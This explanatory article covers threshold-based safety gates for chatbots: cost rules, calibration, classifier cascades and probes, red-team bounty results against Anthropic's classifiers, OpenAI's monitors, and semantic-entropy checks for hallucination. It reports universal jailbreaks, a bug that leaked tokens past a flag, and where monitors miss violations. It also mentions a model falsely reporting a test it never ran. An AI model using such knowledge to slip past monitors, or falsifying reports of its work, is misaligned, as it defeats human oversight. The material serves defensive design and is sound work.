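# Gating chatbot messages by probability scores: how thresholds for deception, rule violations and hallucination work and fail

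## What a scoring gate is and how a score becomes an action

A scoring gate is the part of a chatbot system that turns a score into an action before the user sees a reply. The score is a number from 0 to 1 meant to express how likely a user's message, or the chatbot's draft reply, is to have a given fault. The chatbot answers as usual unless the score reaches a set threshold, in which case the user gets a refusal, a question, or an answer from another source. Mail providers screen spam and banks screen card payments in much the same way.

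Chatbot developers build gates against rule violations, hallucinations and deception. A rule violation is a message or reply that breaks written rules, such as those on weapons or self-harm. A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. Deception is a statement meant to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. Companies commonly sell filters for rule violations, and some sell narrower filters for hallucinations. Researchers still dispute whether anyone can score deception at all.

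The scores come from several kinds of program. A classifier learns from labelled examples and returns one number per category of harm. A guard model is a separate language model trained to label messages or replies as safe or unsafe. A developer can also give a general-purpose language model the text and a list of criteria and ask for a score, or ask the chatbot how sure it is of its own answer. The gate treats the number the same way whatever its source. This is convenient, but it causes many of the problems with gating, because a 0.3 from one program and a 0.3 from another can represent quite different probabilities.

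### One message through the gate

*Moderation & Guardrailing*, a guide for developers from the French AI company Mistral, gives an example of a gate on incoming requests with thresholds of 0.1 for sexual content and 0.1 for self-harm. Mistral's classifier gives a request 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm. Since 0.3 is above 0.1, the gate blocks the request before it reaches the chatbot model, and the developer's program receives error 403 (the web's standard code for "forbidden") instead of a reply. One score above its threshold is enough to block a request, however low the other scores are. Another of Mistral's examples sets a more lenient threshold of 0.3 for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

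If that 0.3 for sexual content is a true probability, the gate blocked a request that was probably harmless. This can still be the right decision if letting a harmful request through is much worse than blocking a harmless one.

A gate can take one of five actions. It can answer, which means letting the message or draft through. It can ask the user a question, such as which of two drugs with similar names they mean. It can cross-check, using another sample, model or source to check the message or draft before deciding. It can fall back, passing the flagged request to a less capable model that answers instead. Or it can refuse, which blocks the message or draft.

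Many products leave the choice of action to the developer. In the guide to its moderation models, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block, and lists human review among the uses. Checking verdicts with a second model costs less than using a human reviewer. *CorrectGuard* (2026) adds a model that estimates how likely a guard model's verdict is to be correct. With Qwen3Guard as the guard model, about 36% of verdicts would need no further review if the developer accepts errors in 10% of those. The other 64% would need another check.

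Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents the fallback in a commercial product. Safety classifiers around several of the company's Claude models, from the small Haiku 5.5 upwards, can decline a request, and the response includes a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio". If the developer has switched fallback on, the same request is retried on another model, and the response identifies the model that answered. For some categories, such as requests that the model write out its internal reasoning, Anthropic recommends no fallback and the refusal stands. Once a conversation has fallen back, later messages go straight to the second model for about an hour, so a single flag can determine which model the user talks to for the rest of a session.

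A refusal can be a bare error code or a conversational reply. Slack gives the example of a worker who asks its assistant to name the most unproductive colleague. The assistant declines and may suggest a different question.

### Settings in real products

The form of the threshold varies between products. Slack offers administrators three settings, Maximum, Default and None, without numbers. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the developer interface for its Gemini models, lists four: off, block only at high probability, block at medium and above, and block at low and above. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these adjustable filters are off by default because Google considers the model's own behaviour sufficient for most uses. Developers cannot turn off a separate set of protections, such as those against child abuse material. Google's named levels correspond to numerical scores. In a sample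 response in *Safety and content filters*, which covers Google's platform for businesses, a filter blocks a reply with a probability of 0.954 for dangerous content, which Google's scale rates as "high".

Hallucination scores can run in the opposite direction. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a filter that compares a reply with a source document and returns a grounding score, where a high score means the reply is well supported by the document. With a threshold of 0.7, the gate blocks every reply that scores lower. If a developer reused the 0.1 threshold from a violation filter, the gate would block almost nothing.

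In Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, a second language model scores messages out of 100 against weighted criteria. For incoming messages, the default weights are 40 for containing no injected instructions, 35 for containing no jailbreaks and 25 for relevance to the topic. The gate blocks any message that scores below the pass mark, which varies by judge from 70 to 75. If the score is a plain weighted sum, a message whose only fault is an injected instruction scores 60 and is blocked, while one that is only off topic scores 75 and passes. The developer may want this result, but the score is a grade rather than a probability, so 75 does not mean a 25% chance of a violation.

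Research systems set more specific thresholds. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for text and images, lists thresholds for dozens of categories, with separate ones for queries and responses. They range from 10% to 99%. In one version of the guard, the threshold for the second of two health categories is 47% for the user's query and 99% for the model's response. For the first health category, three versions of the guard have thresholds of 71%, 61% and 26% on text queries, even though the harm is the same. The most likely explanation is that the versions score on different scales, and each threshold corrects for its own scale.

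The scorer can fail, leaving the gate with no score to compare with its threshold. Mistral lets developers choose to block a request when the scoring service fails, as if the message had broken a rule. OpenAI's interface returns an error in place of the scores, and the developer's program has to check for it. Anthropic describes another kind of failure, in which the fallback model is overloaded and the user gets the original refusal. A message that would normally be answered can therefore be refused when demand is high.

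Chatbots usually stream a reply to the screen as they write it, but OpenAI's scores for a streamed reply arrive only once the whole text is complete. AWS warns that with streaming, a user can see an entire irrelevant reply before the filter marks it. A gate on replies can block a reply only if the developer holds the text back until the score arrives, which makes the user wait longer.

### What each score is about

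A request can break a rule when the reply does not, and the reverse is also true. For example, a chatbot may politely refuse a criminal request or give a dangerous answer to an ordinary question about household chemicals. OpenAI therefore returns separate scores for the input and the output, and it cautions that even a refusal can set off the output filter if it discusses the harmful subject. For chatbots that operate other software, Cloudera adds a check on the command the model is about to send to a tool and another on the data that comes back, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

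Either the user or the model may be deceptive. A user may falsely claim to be a nurse to obtain drug doses, or a model may report running a test that it never ran. The gate can judge the user's claim only by its wording, because the relevant facts lie outside the conversation. The developer has more evidence for checking the model's claim, including logs of what the model did. Someone who asks for a fake bank email to deceive a third person is not deceiving the chatbot, so if the rules forbid such emails, the request counts as a rule violation, not deception.

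A hallucination score on a user's question is assigned before there is a reply to check, so it can only mean one of two things. It may be a forecast that the reply will be wrong, as with a question about the birthplace of an obscure footballer. Or it may mark a false premise, as when a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity (he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect). A forecast of error is a reason to look the matter up or say "I don't know", whereas a false premise needs correcting, which a chatbot that knows the subject well can do at once.

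Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguishes a model's forecast about a question from its judgement of a particular draft answer. The forecast, P(IK), comes from asking the model before it answers whether it knows the answer. The judgement, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own proposed answer is correct. AWS's grounding check also needs a draft, so it runs only on output.

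AWS also scores whether the source supports a reply, rather than whether the reply is true. If the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, the reply "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. But a reply that repeats an error in the source would count as grounded. In the older of AWS's two versions, a reasonable inference that the source does not spell out also lowers the score.

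### Four outcomes and a rule for the threshold

A gate that can only pass or block a message has four possible outcomes. It is correct when it blocks a faulty message (a true positive) or passes a sound one (a true negative). The two possible errors are blocking a harmless message or a correct answer (a false positive, or false alarm) and passing a faulty one (a false negative, or miss). Raising the threshold of a violation gate reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

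How far to go depends on what each error costs. The idea goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), on machines that recognise patterns and may decline to classify a doubtful one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold for a choice between two actions. Let p be the probability that a message is a violation, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let right decisions cost nothing. If the gate answers, it loses C_FN whenever the message was a violation, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. If it refuses, it loses C_FP whenever the message was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Refusing is cheaper when

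p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrong refusal has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01. For a message with a 2% chance of being a violation, the expected loss is 1.98 for answering and 0.98 for refusing, so the gate should refuse even though the message is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can rationally decline a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

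The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad a miss would have to be compared with a false alarm. If the scores are true probabilities, Mistral's threshold of 0.1 for sexual content fits a developer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The 99% threshold in *PGuard* would imply that wrongly stopping a reply about health is 99 times as bad as letting a harmful one through. Hardly anyone believes that, which is another reason to doubt that those scores are probabilities.

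Chow's own version, as restated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, differs in that declining carries a fixed loss whether or not the classifier would have been right. The classifier should decline when the expected loss from deciding exceeds that fixed loss. This suits a gate that hands doubtful cases to a person who spends the same time on each. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the corresponding rule for language models that either act or hand over to a human. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from a handover, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The tolerable chance of error is thus 1/4 in Chow's form, compared with 1/5 in Elkan's for the same two losses. With losses of 1 and 99, the two results differ by only about 0.0001.

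Some misses do more harm than others, however, and a probability doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. Google illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may well have the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. The basic Gemini interface blocks on probability alone. Google's business platform scores severity separately and by default blocks when either score reaches the chosen level. This is an improvement, but weighing misses by their harm would also mean lowering the probability needed for a refusal as severity rises. Setting a separate threshold for each category does this roughly.

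Doctors have used such thresholds for longer. A doctor who suspects tuberculosis but cannot confirm it must decide how probable the disease has to be before treatment is worth its harms. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find that number. Calculations from costs and benefits gave 2–3%, while clinicians who named a threshold by intuition said 20–50%. One explanation in the review is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. If so, the gap may not be a mistake, since the calculation may have left out something doctors care about. Still, a product team that picks a threshold by intuition could easily be off by a factor of ten and never find out.

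Developers who will not put a number on how bad a harm is can instead choose a tolerable error rate and look for a threshold that keeps to it. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports one such attempt on recognising what a request is about, in which the gate could accept 52.8% of one model's decisions with a guarantee at 90% confidence. The guarantee does not extend to kinds of request that the developer did not expect when tuning the threshold, so those need their own threshold or an explicit "none of these" option.

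### When the gate can take a second look

A cross-check adds a third action and replaces the single threshold with two. If the losses stay at 1 for a wrong refusal and 99 for a wrong answer, and a perfect check adds a loss of 0.2 whether or not the message is a violation, the gate should check whenever both other actions have an expected loss above 0.2. Answering has an expected loss of 99p, which is below 0.2 when p is below about 0.002. Refusing has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is below 0.2 only when p is above 0.8. So the gate should answer below about 0.002, check between there and 0.8, and refuse above 0.8. A message with a 50% chance of being a violation, which the simple gate refused because it was above the old threshold of 0.01, is now checked.

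If the check instead misses 10% of violations but still never raises a false alarm, the expected loss from checking is 0.2 + 0.1 × 99 × p, or 0.2 + 9.9p. This equals the expected loss from refusing, 1 − p, when p is about 0.073. Even a 10% miss rate therefore lowers the upper threshold from 0.8 to about 0.07.

This happens because each missed violation costs 99. At p = 0.5, a perfect check costs 0.2, while a refusal costs 0.5. The flawed check misses one violation in ten, so 5% of messages at that score are violations that get answered. Those misses alone cost an average of 4.95 per message, about ten times the cost of refusing every message. The flawed check is therefore worth using only when violations are rare. The fee matters much less. If the same flawed check were free, refusal would become the best option from p = 0.09 instead of 0.07.

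| Share of violations the check misses | Answer below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0020 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.0022 | 0.073 |
| 50% | 0.0040 | 0.016 |

At a miss rate of about 80% the two thresholds meet near 0.01, and the check is no longer worth buying for any message.

Doctors know this structure as the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a further test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the threshold at which the decision changes. If the doctor would treat even after a negative result, there is no point in testing. A second opinion is equally pointless if a gate would refuse the request even when that opinion is reassuring.

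The calculations above may overstate how well the check works, because they assume that it misses 10% of violations of every kind. If the second model learned from much the same data as the first, it may miss the same violations that the first model scored low, which are the ones the gate sends for checking. Adding a second stage can also either save money or increase the cost. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, a cheap first stage trained on the gate's own categories passed a minority of its cases to a better hosted model, at under half the cost of using the hosted model for every case. Another pairing, without such training, cost more than twice as much as using its second stage alone.

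### Calibration and discrimination

This arithmetic is valid only if p is a real probability. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of all items scored at 0.8 have the fault. Discrimination is how well a score ranks faulty items above sound ones, whatever its values, and a score can have either property without the other.

Suppose two scorers rate the same ten messages, two of which are violations. Scorer A gives every message 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated, since two in ten of the messages scored at 0.2 are violations, but it is useless because no threshold can separate the violations from the harmless messages. Scorer B gives the two violations 0.7 and the eight harmless messages 0.6. It is badly calibrated, since all of the messages at 0.7 are violations and none of those at 0.6 are, but it ranks both violations above every harmless message. Under the cost rule with a threshold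 of 0.01, the gate refuses all ten messages with either scorer. But a developer who has labelled examples and sees how B behaves can set the threshold at 0.65 and make no errors.

Three measures are in common use. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, where a fault counts as 1 and no fault as 0. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. Expected calibration error sorts items into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of faults, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more items. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

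| | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scorer B | 0.306 | 0.54 | 1 |

A wins on the first two measures, and any sensible developer would take B.

Scores like B's are common. Elkan describes them in naive Bayes, an older family of classifiers whose estimates crowd towards 0 and 1 although their ranking tends to be right. He advises finding the threshold by trial on real data instead of using the formula. The other remedy is to calibrate the scores first, by learning from labelled examples what share of items at each score really has the fault. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) insists on keeping two steps separate, first calibrating the probability and then using the costs to set the threshold. If a developer stretches the scores until the total cost looks good, the scores are no longer the probabilities that the cost formula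 needs.

A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be right on average but far off on individual tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred several language models' estimates from how often the models handed decisions to a human. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in individual test conditions they ranged from 38 points too low, on loan applications, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. A gate with one threshold for both tasks would have sent far too many loan decisions to a human and let through toxicity judgements that needed human review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias has the same effect as shifting the threshold. If a model overestimates its accuracy by ten points, a rule to act at 75% becomes a rule to act at 65%.

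Repairs are also not permanent. Mistral and OpenAI both plan to keep improving the models behind their scores, and both warn developers that rules built on the raw numbers may need recalibration. After a model changes, a threshold of 0.1 may stop a different set of messages than it did when the developer tested it. Google, by contrast, keeps the filter for each released Gemini model fixed and makes changes only with new models.

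## The case for a separate classifier that blocks above a threshold

One way to build a gate is to have a separate classifier, rather than the chatbot, decide what to block. The main argument for this is that a jailbreak targets the chatbot. If the chatbot also judges which requests are dangerous, a user who gets it to drop its rules has beaten both safeguards at once. With a separate classifier that only scores messages, the same message still has to score below the threshold.

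The other argument is that a separate classifier is easier to maintain. Developers who find a hole in it can retrain it or lower its threshold without changing the chatbot's answers about cooking or tax. Changing the chatbot itself is less predictable. In preliminary experiments reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning models on successful attacks often failed to generalize to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to code.

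Developers can also test each part alone. Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of the prompts that testers had written to break their system, with different safeguards switched on. A version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the user's input lowered it to 2%, and adding another on the model's output lowered it to 0.5%. However, these classifiers were a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and almost any gate would look strong if it refused that much.

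### From written rules to a score

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a constitution, a set of written rules for what a classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules include a harmful list, with items such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and a harmless list, with items such as listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not mustard gas. The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily learn to block all chemistry.

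A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a model that it has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, which writes requests for every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic then makes more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless requests from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. To cover a new danger, developers edit the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting and labelling real ones.

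The 2025 design uses two classifiers trained on this material. The input classifier scores the user's message. The output classifier scores the reply after every token (a word or part of a word), each time estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. As soon as one of these scores exceeds the threshold, the gate stops the reply. The developer can therefore show the reply as it is generated, whereas OpenAI's moderation scores require holding back the whole text until a score arrives. But the user may already have read the beginning of a harmful reply before it is stopped, and a single mistakenly high score can cut off a harmless reply.

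The gate also has to act on the score immediately. During testing, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues traced one tester's apparent complete defeat of the classifiers to this error.

About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a subject, but none of them reported one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. To reduce refusals, Anthropic extended the harmless list and recalibrated the thresholds. It also built the classifiers on a smaller model to use less computing power.

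In automated tests of this improved version in early 2025, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The refusal figure also applies only to rules about chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

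A public trial in February 2025 was a harder test than the automated one. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The main advantage of a separate classifier is that developers can retrain it as soon as someone breaks it, and Anthropic didn't do this during the trial. Still, the 4.4% from the automated test was evidently a poor guide to what determined people could achieve in a week.

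### Reading the whole exchange

The two classifiers of 2025 each judged one side of the conversation, so they could miss a reply that looks harmless unless it is read alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the reply as it is generated. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if an attack obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

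That is about half the old rate, but the counts are small. At the old rate, one would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The improvement is plausible but far from certain. The change also raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%, because a larger model now had to read every reply.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on detecting objects in images, where a lightweight layer quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

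In Anthropic's first cascade, the screening classifier cost about a third as much to run as the better classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the better classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43. Screening accounts for 77% of that, so Anthropic needed a cheaper screening classifier; escalating fewer exchanges would have saved little.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. The chatbot already computes these numbers as it writes, so the probe adds little more than a weighted sum for each token. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. In training, they average the probe's output over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not stop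 a reply.

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% to an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the exchange. If the probe's own computation is negligible, the system's total is about 0.055 on the scale above, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% in 2025.

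For an escalated exchange, the gate combines both scores. It first converts each score p into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. It then takes a weighted average:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × external logit.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange 0.9 and the external classifier gives it 0.02. The logits are 2.20 and −3.89, and their weighted average is −0.54, which converts to a final score of 0.37. If the probe had given 0.999 instead, the final score would be 0.89. With a refusal threshold of 0.5, the chatbot would answer in the first case and refuse in the second, although the external classifier's score is the same. This fits the earlier arithmetic on second looks, where a check that sometimes misses violations should not be able to clear the most suspicious messages.

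A second check also helps more if its mistakes differ from the first's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an external classifier agreed less on how to rank attempted jailbreaks than two external classifiers did. Similarly, according to *Exstill* (2026), a Google probe that defers to Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of traffic performs better than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

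A probe gives up some of the separateness that makes an external classifier attractive. It reads the activations of one model, so developers have to train a new probe when they replace the chatbot, whereas they can keep an external classifier. But a gate that uses a probe still does not rely on what the chatbot says about the request.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's. At the old pair's rate, this much testing would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had already found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the final system may have one too.

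### Why the probe's threshold can be loose

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which means that it scored live traffic without acting on the scores. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Out of a million exchanges, the figures work out as follows:

| | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Passed by the probe | 945,000 |
| Escalated by the probe | 55,000 |
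| Escalated, then cleared | 54,500 |
| Escalated, then refused | 500 |

If the probe could refuse exchanges by itself at the same threshold, 55,000 users would get a refusal instead of 500. Most of the probe's flags are false alarms, but nearly all of these only use some computing time, and the user never notices them.

Nothing checks the 945,000 exchanges that the probe passes, so the violations it misses go through. Suppose 100 of the million exchanges are real violations, and the external classifier catches 90% of those that reach it. If the probe has a low threshold and escalates 98 of the 100, the system stops about 88. If the developer raises the threshold so that the probe escalates only 5,000 exchanges, including 80 of the violations, the system stops 72. The higher threshold saves 50,000 runs of the external classifier but lets through 16 more violations.

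A stage's recall is the share of real violations it flags. In a cascade the recalls multiply (0.98 × 0.90 is about 0.88), so the system cannot catch more than its first stage does. For the first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the screening threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data, and relied on the better classifier to keep refusals down.

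### A threshold from a budget of refusals

The developers set all these thresholds by deciding how many refusals they can tolerate and finding the value that produces that number, not by using Elkan's cost rule. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. With 100,000 such conversations, the developer would score them all, sort them by score and place the threshold just below the hundredth highest score.

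It makes no difference whether that score is 0.3 or 0.97. The scores must reliably separate messages that should be blocked from those that shouldn't, but they don't have to be calibrated, so the method also suits guard models whose scores are not true probabilities.

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues had two thresholds to set, one for input and one for output, so they tried many combinations. They kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on wrong refusals:

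- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on longer WildChat conversations
- at most 5% on single WildChat questions
- at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a test for models that refuse too much.

A product team will usually find it easier to set a false-alarm budget, meaning how many users in a thousand it is willing to turn away wrongly, than to say how many wrong refusals are as bad as one leaked weapons recipe. But choosing a budget implicitly sets that ratio too. Suppose a slightly lower threshold would stop one more violation per million exchanges and refuse 200 more harmless ones. A team that rejects the lower threshold to stay within its budget is treating a miss as less than 200 times as bad as a false alarm. I suspect few teams would defend that ratio for mass-casualty weapons if they saw it written down. The team can also set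 a larger budget if a false alarm is less of a burden on the user, as with Claude Fable 5's fallback to another model.

The budget should apply to a fixed sample of ordinary conversations, as it does here, not to live traffic. If the number of attackers doubled and the team kept live refusals at 0.05%, it would have to raise the threshold just when more people were trying to get past the classifier.

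Budgets also complicate the comparison between the two generations. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals. But the 0.38% was an increase over an unguarded model in a small sample, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the 2025 design and measured it alongside the newer ones:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries | Refusals on live traffic |
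|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In this comparison, the final system refuses about a third less often than the rebuilt 2025 design, but slightly more often than the two intermediate systems. The reduction in computation is much larger and much less open to doubt.

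### What an average refusal rate leaves out

The live figure of 0.05% may not be a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the gate stops. Cunningham and colleagues define the figure as the proportion of queries refused, which includes correct refusals, but Anthropic's summary describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

As long as violations are rare, counting them in the total makes little difference to the average. Suppose 1,000 of a million exchanges are violations and all 500 refusals are mistakes. The false-positive rate is then 500 out of 999,000, or still about 0.05%. If some refusals were correct, it is lower. The refusal rate in live traffic therefore works as a ceiling on the false-positive rate, although it does not show what share of refusals were mistakes.

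The more serious problem is that the average covers all users, most of whom never ask about anything near the forbidden subjects. Suppose 1% of exchanges are about chemistry or biology, and all 500 refusals are mistakes made in those exchanges. Then 500 of those 10,000 exchanges, or 5%, are wrongly refused. A student who asks twenty chemistry questions in an evening would get one mistaken refusal on average.

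There is some evidence that mistakes cluster this way. Sharma and colleagues found the rise in false positives more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers they compared it with.

Defenders of the budget method can reply that a developer can set more than one budget. The 2025 limit on OR-Bench was already a separate budget for a difficult kind of harmless request, and Sharma and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmless chemistry conversations and technical exam questions. A developer could also limit blocking to, say, 1% of harmless chemistry conversations. I think this reply is right, but a stricter limit for chemistry means a higher threshold there, which is also where the violations are, so the gate will miss more of them unless the classifier improves.

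### OpenAI's two stages

OpenAI's monitors for biological requests are also a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage, a fast classifier, determines only whether the content is related to biology, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for harm. If the content is about biology, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, decides whether the user may see the response. *Exstill* reports that the monitors ran on all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models and covered user messages, tool calls and final answers.

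A topic classifier should reach high recall more easily, since a question about growing a pathogen is recognisably about biology even when its purpose is unclear. But it also escalates students' biology homework, so the reasoning model, which costs more per exchange than a small classifier, has to separate the homework from the violations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company worries less about a single biological answer that gets past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and the effects of refusals, blocks and bans would accumulate along the way. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about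 0.6%.

Both arguments depend on the steps being independent and on attackers not being able to retry freely. The steps aren't independent against a universal jailbreak, because whatever works on the first step will probably work on the other nine. This is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Bans matter because they limit retries.

Cyberattacks are harder to catch with a gate that judges one exchange at a time. OpenAI points out that a user can combine individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and tools to cause harm. Each step might correctly score below the threshold. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns, and adds offline detection to its real-time monitors.

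OpenAI also runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful actions the model takes without the user asking for them, whenever people outside the company use Astra with tools. The monitor inspects the model's reasoning and actions as they happen and intervenes in severe cases. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power, so Anthropic's 1% is not a reliable estimate for monitoring in general.

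## The case for scoring answers for hallucination and checking the doubtful ones

A classifier that has learned written rules is little help against hallucinations. A request for a nerve agent reads differently from a request for a cake recipe, but "She was born in Leeds in 1931" reads the same whether or not it is true. To catch a false claim like this, a gate needs either a source to compare it with or some sign that the model was guessing.

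Looking up every claim would be slow and expensive, and most lookups would only confirm what the model already had right. People who favour this kind of gate measure the model's doubt from outside with an inexpensive test, and run a full check only when the doubt is high. The developer sets the threshold, so a pharmacy can check more answers than a trivia game that uses the same model. Doubt can show up as disagreement between repeated answers, in the model's own estimate of its accuracy, or in its internal activations. A developer who has source documents can also compare the answer with them.

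### Disagreement between repeated answers

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this variation to measure a model's uncertainty. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, because they depend on the random choice of words.

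The gate first samples several answers, ten in the main experiments. A language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally, the gate computes how spread out the answers are over the groups. In the simplest version, it adds up −p × ln p over the groups, where p is the share of samples in a group. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

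Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and six of the ten samples give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1929. The semantic entropy is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.90 nats.

With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the gate would hold back the answer and look up the date. Other splits give these results:

| How the ten samples fall into groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
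|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | answer | answer |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | answer | answer |
| 6, 4 | 0.67 | check | answer |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | check | check |
| 10 different answers | 2.30 | check | check |

A threshold can be too high to catch a two-way split like this 6–4 one. When a model's samples contain only two answers, the entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, even if they split evenly. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore never flag the sotorasib question if only those two answers came up.

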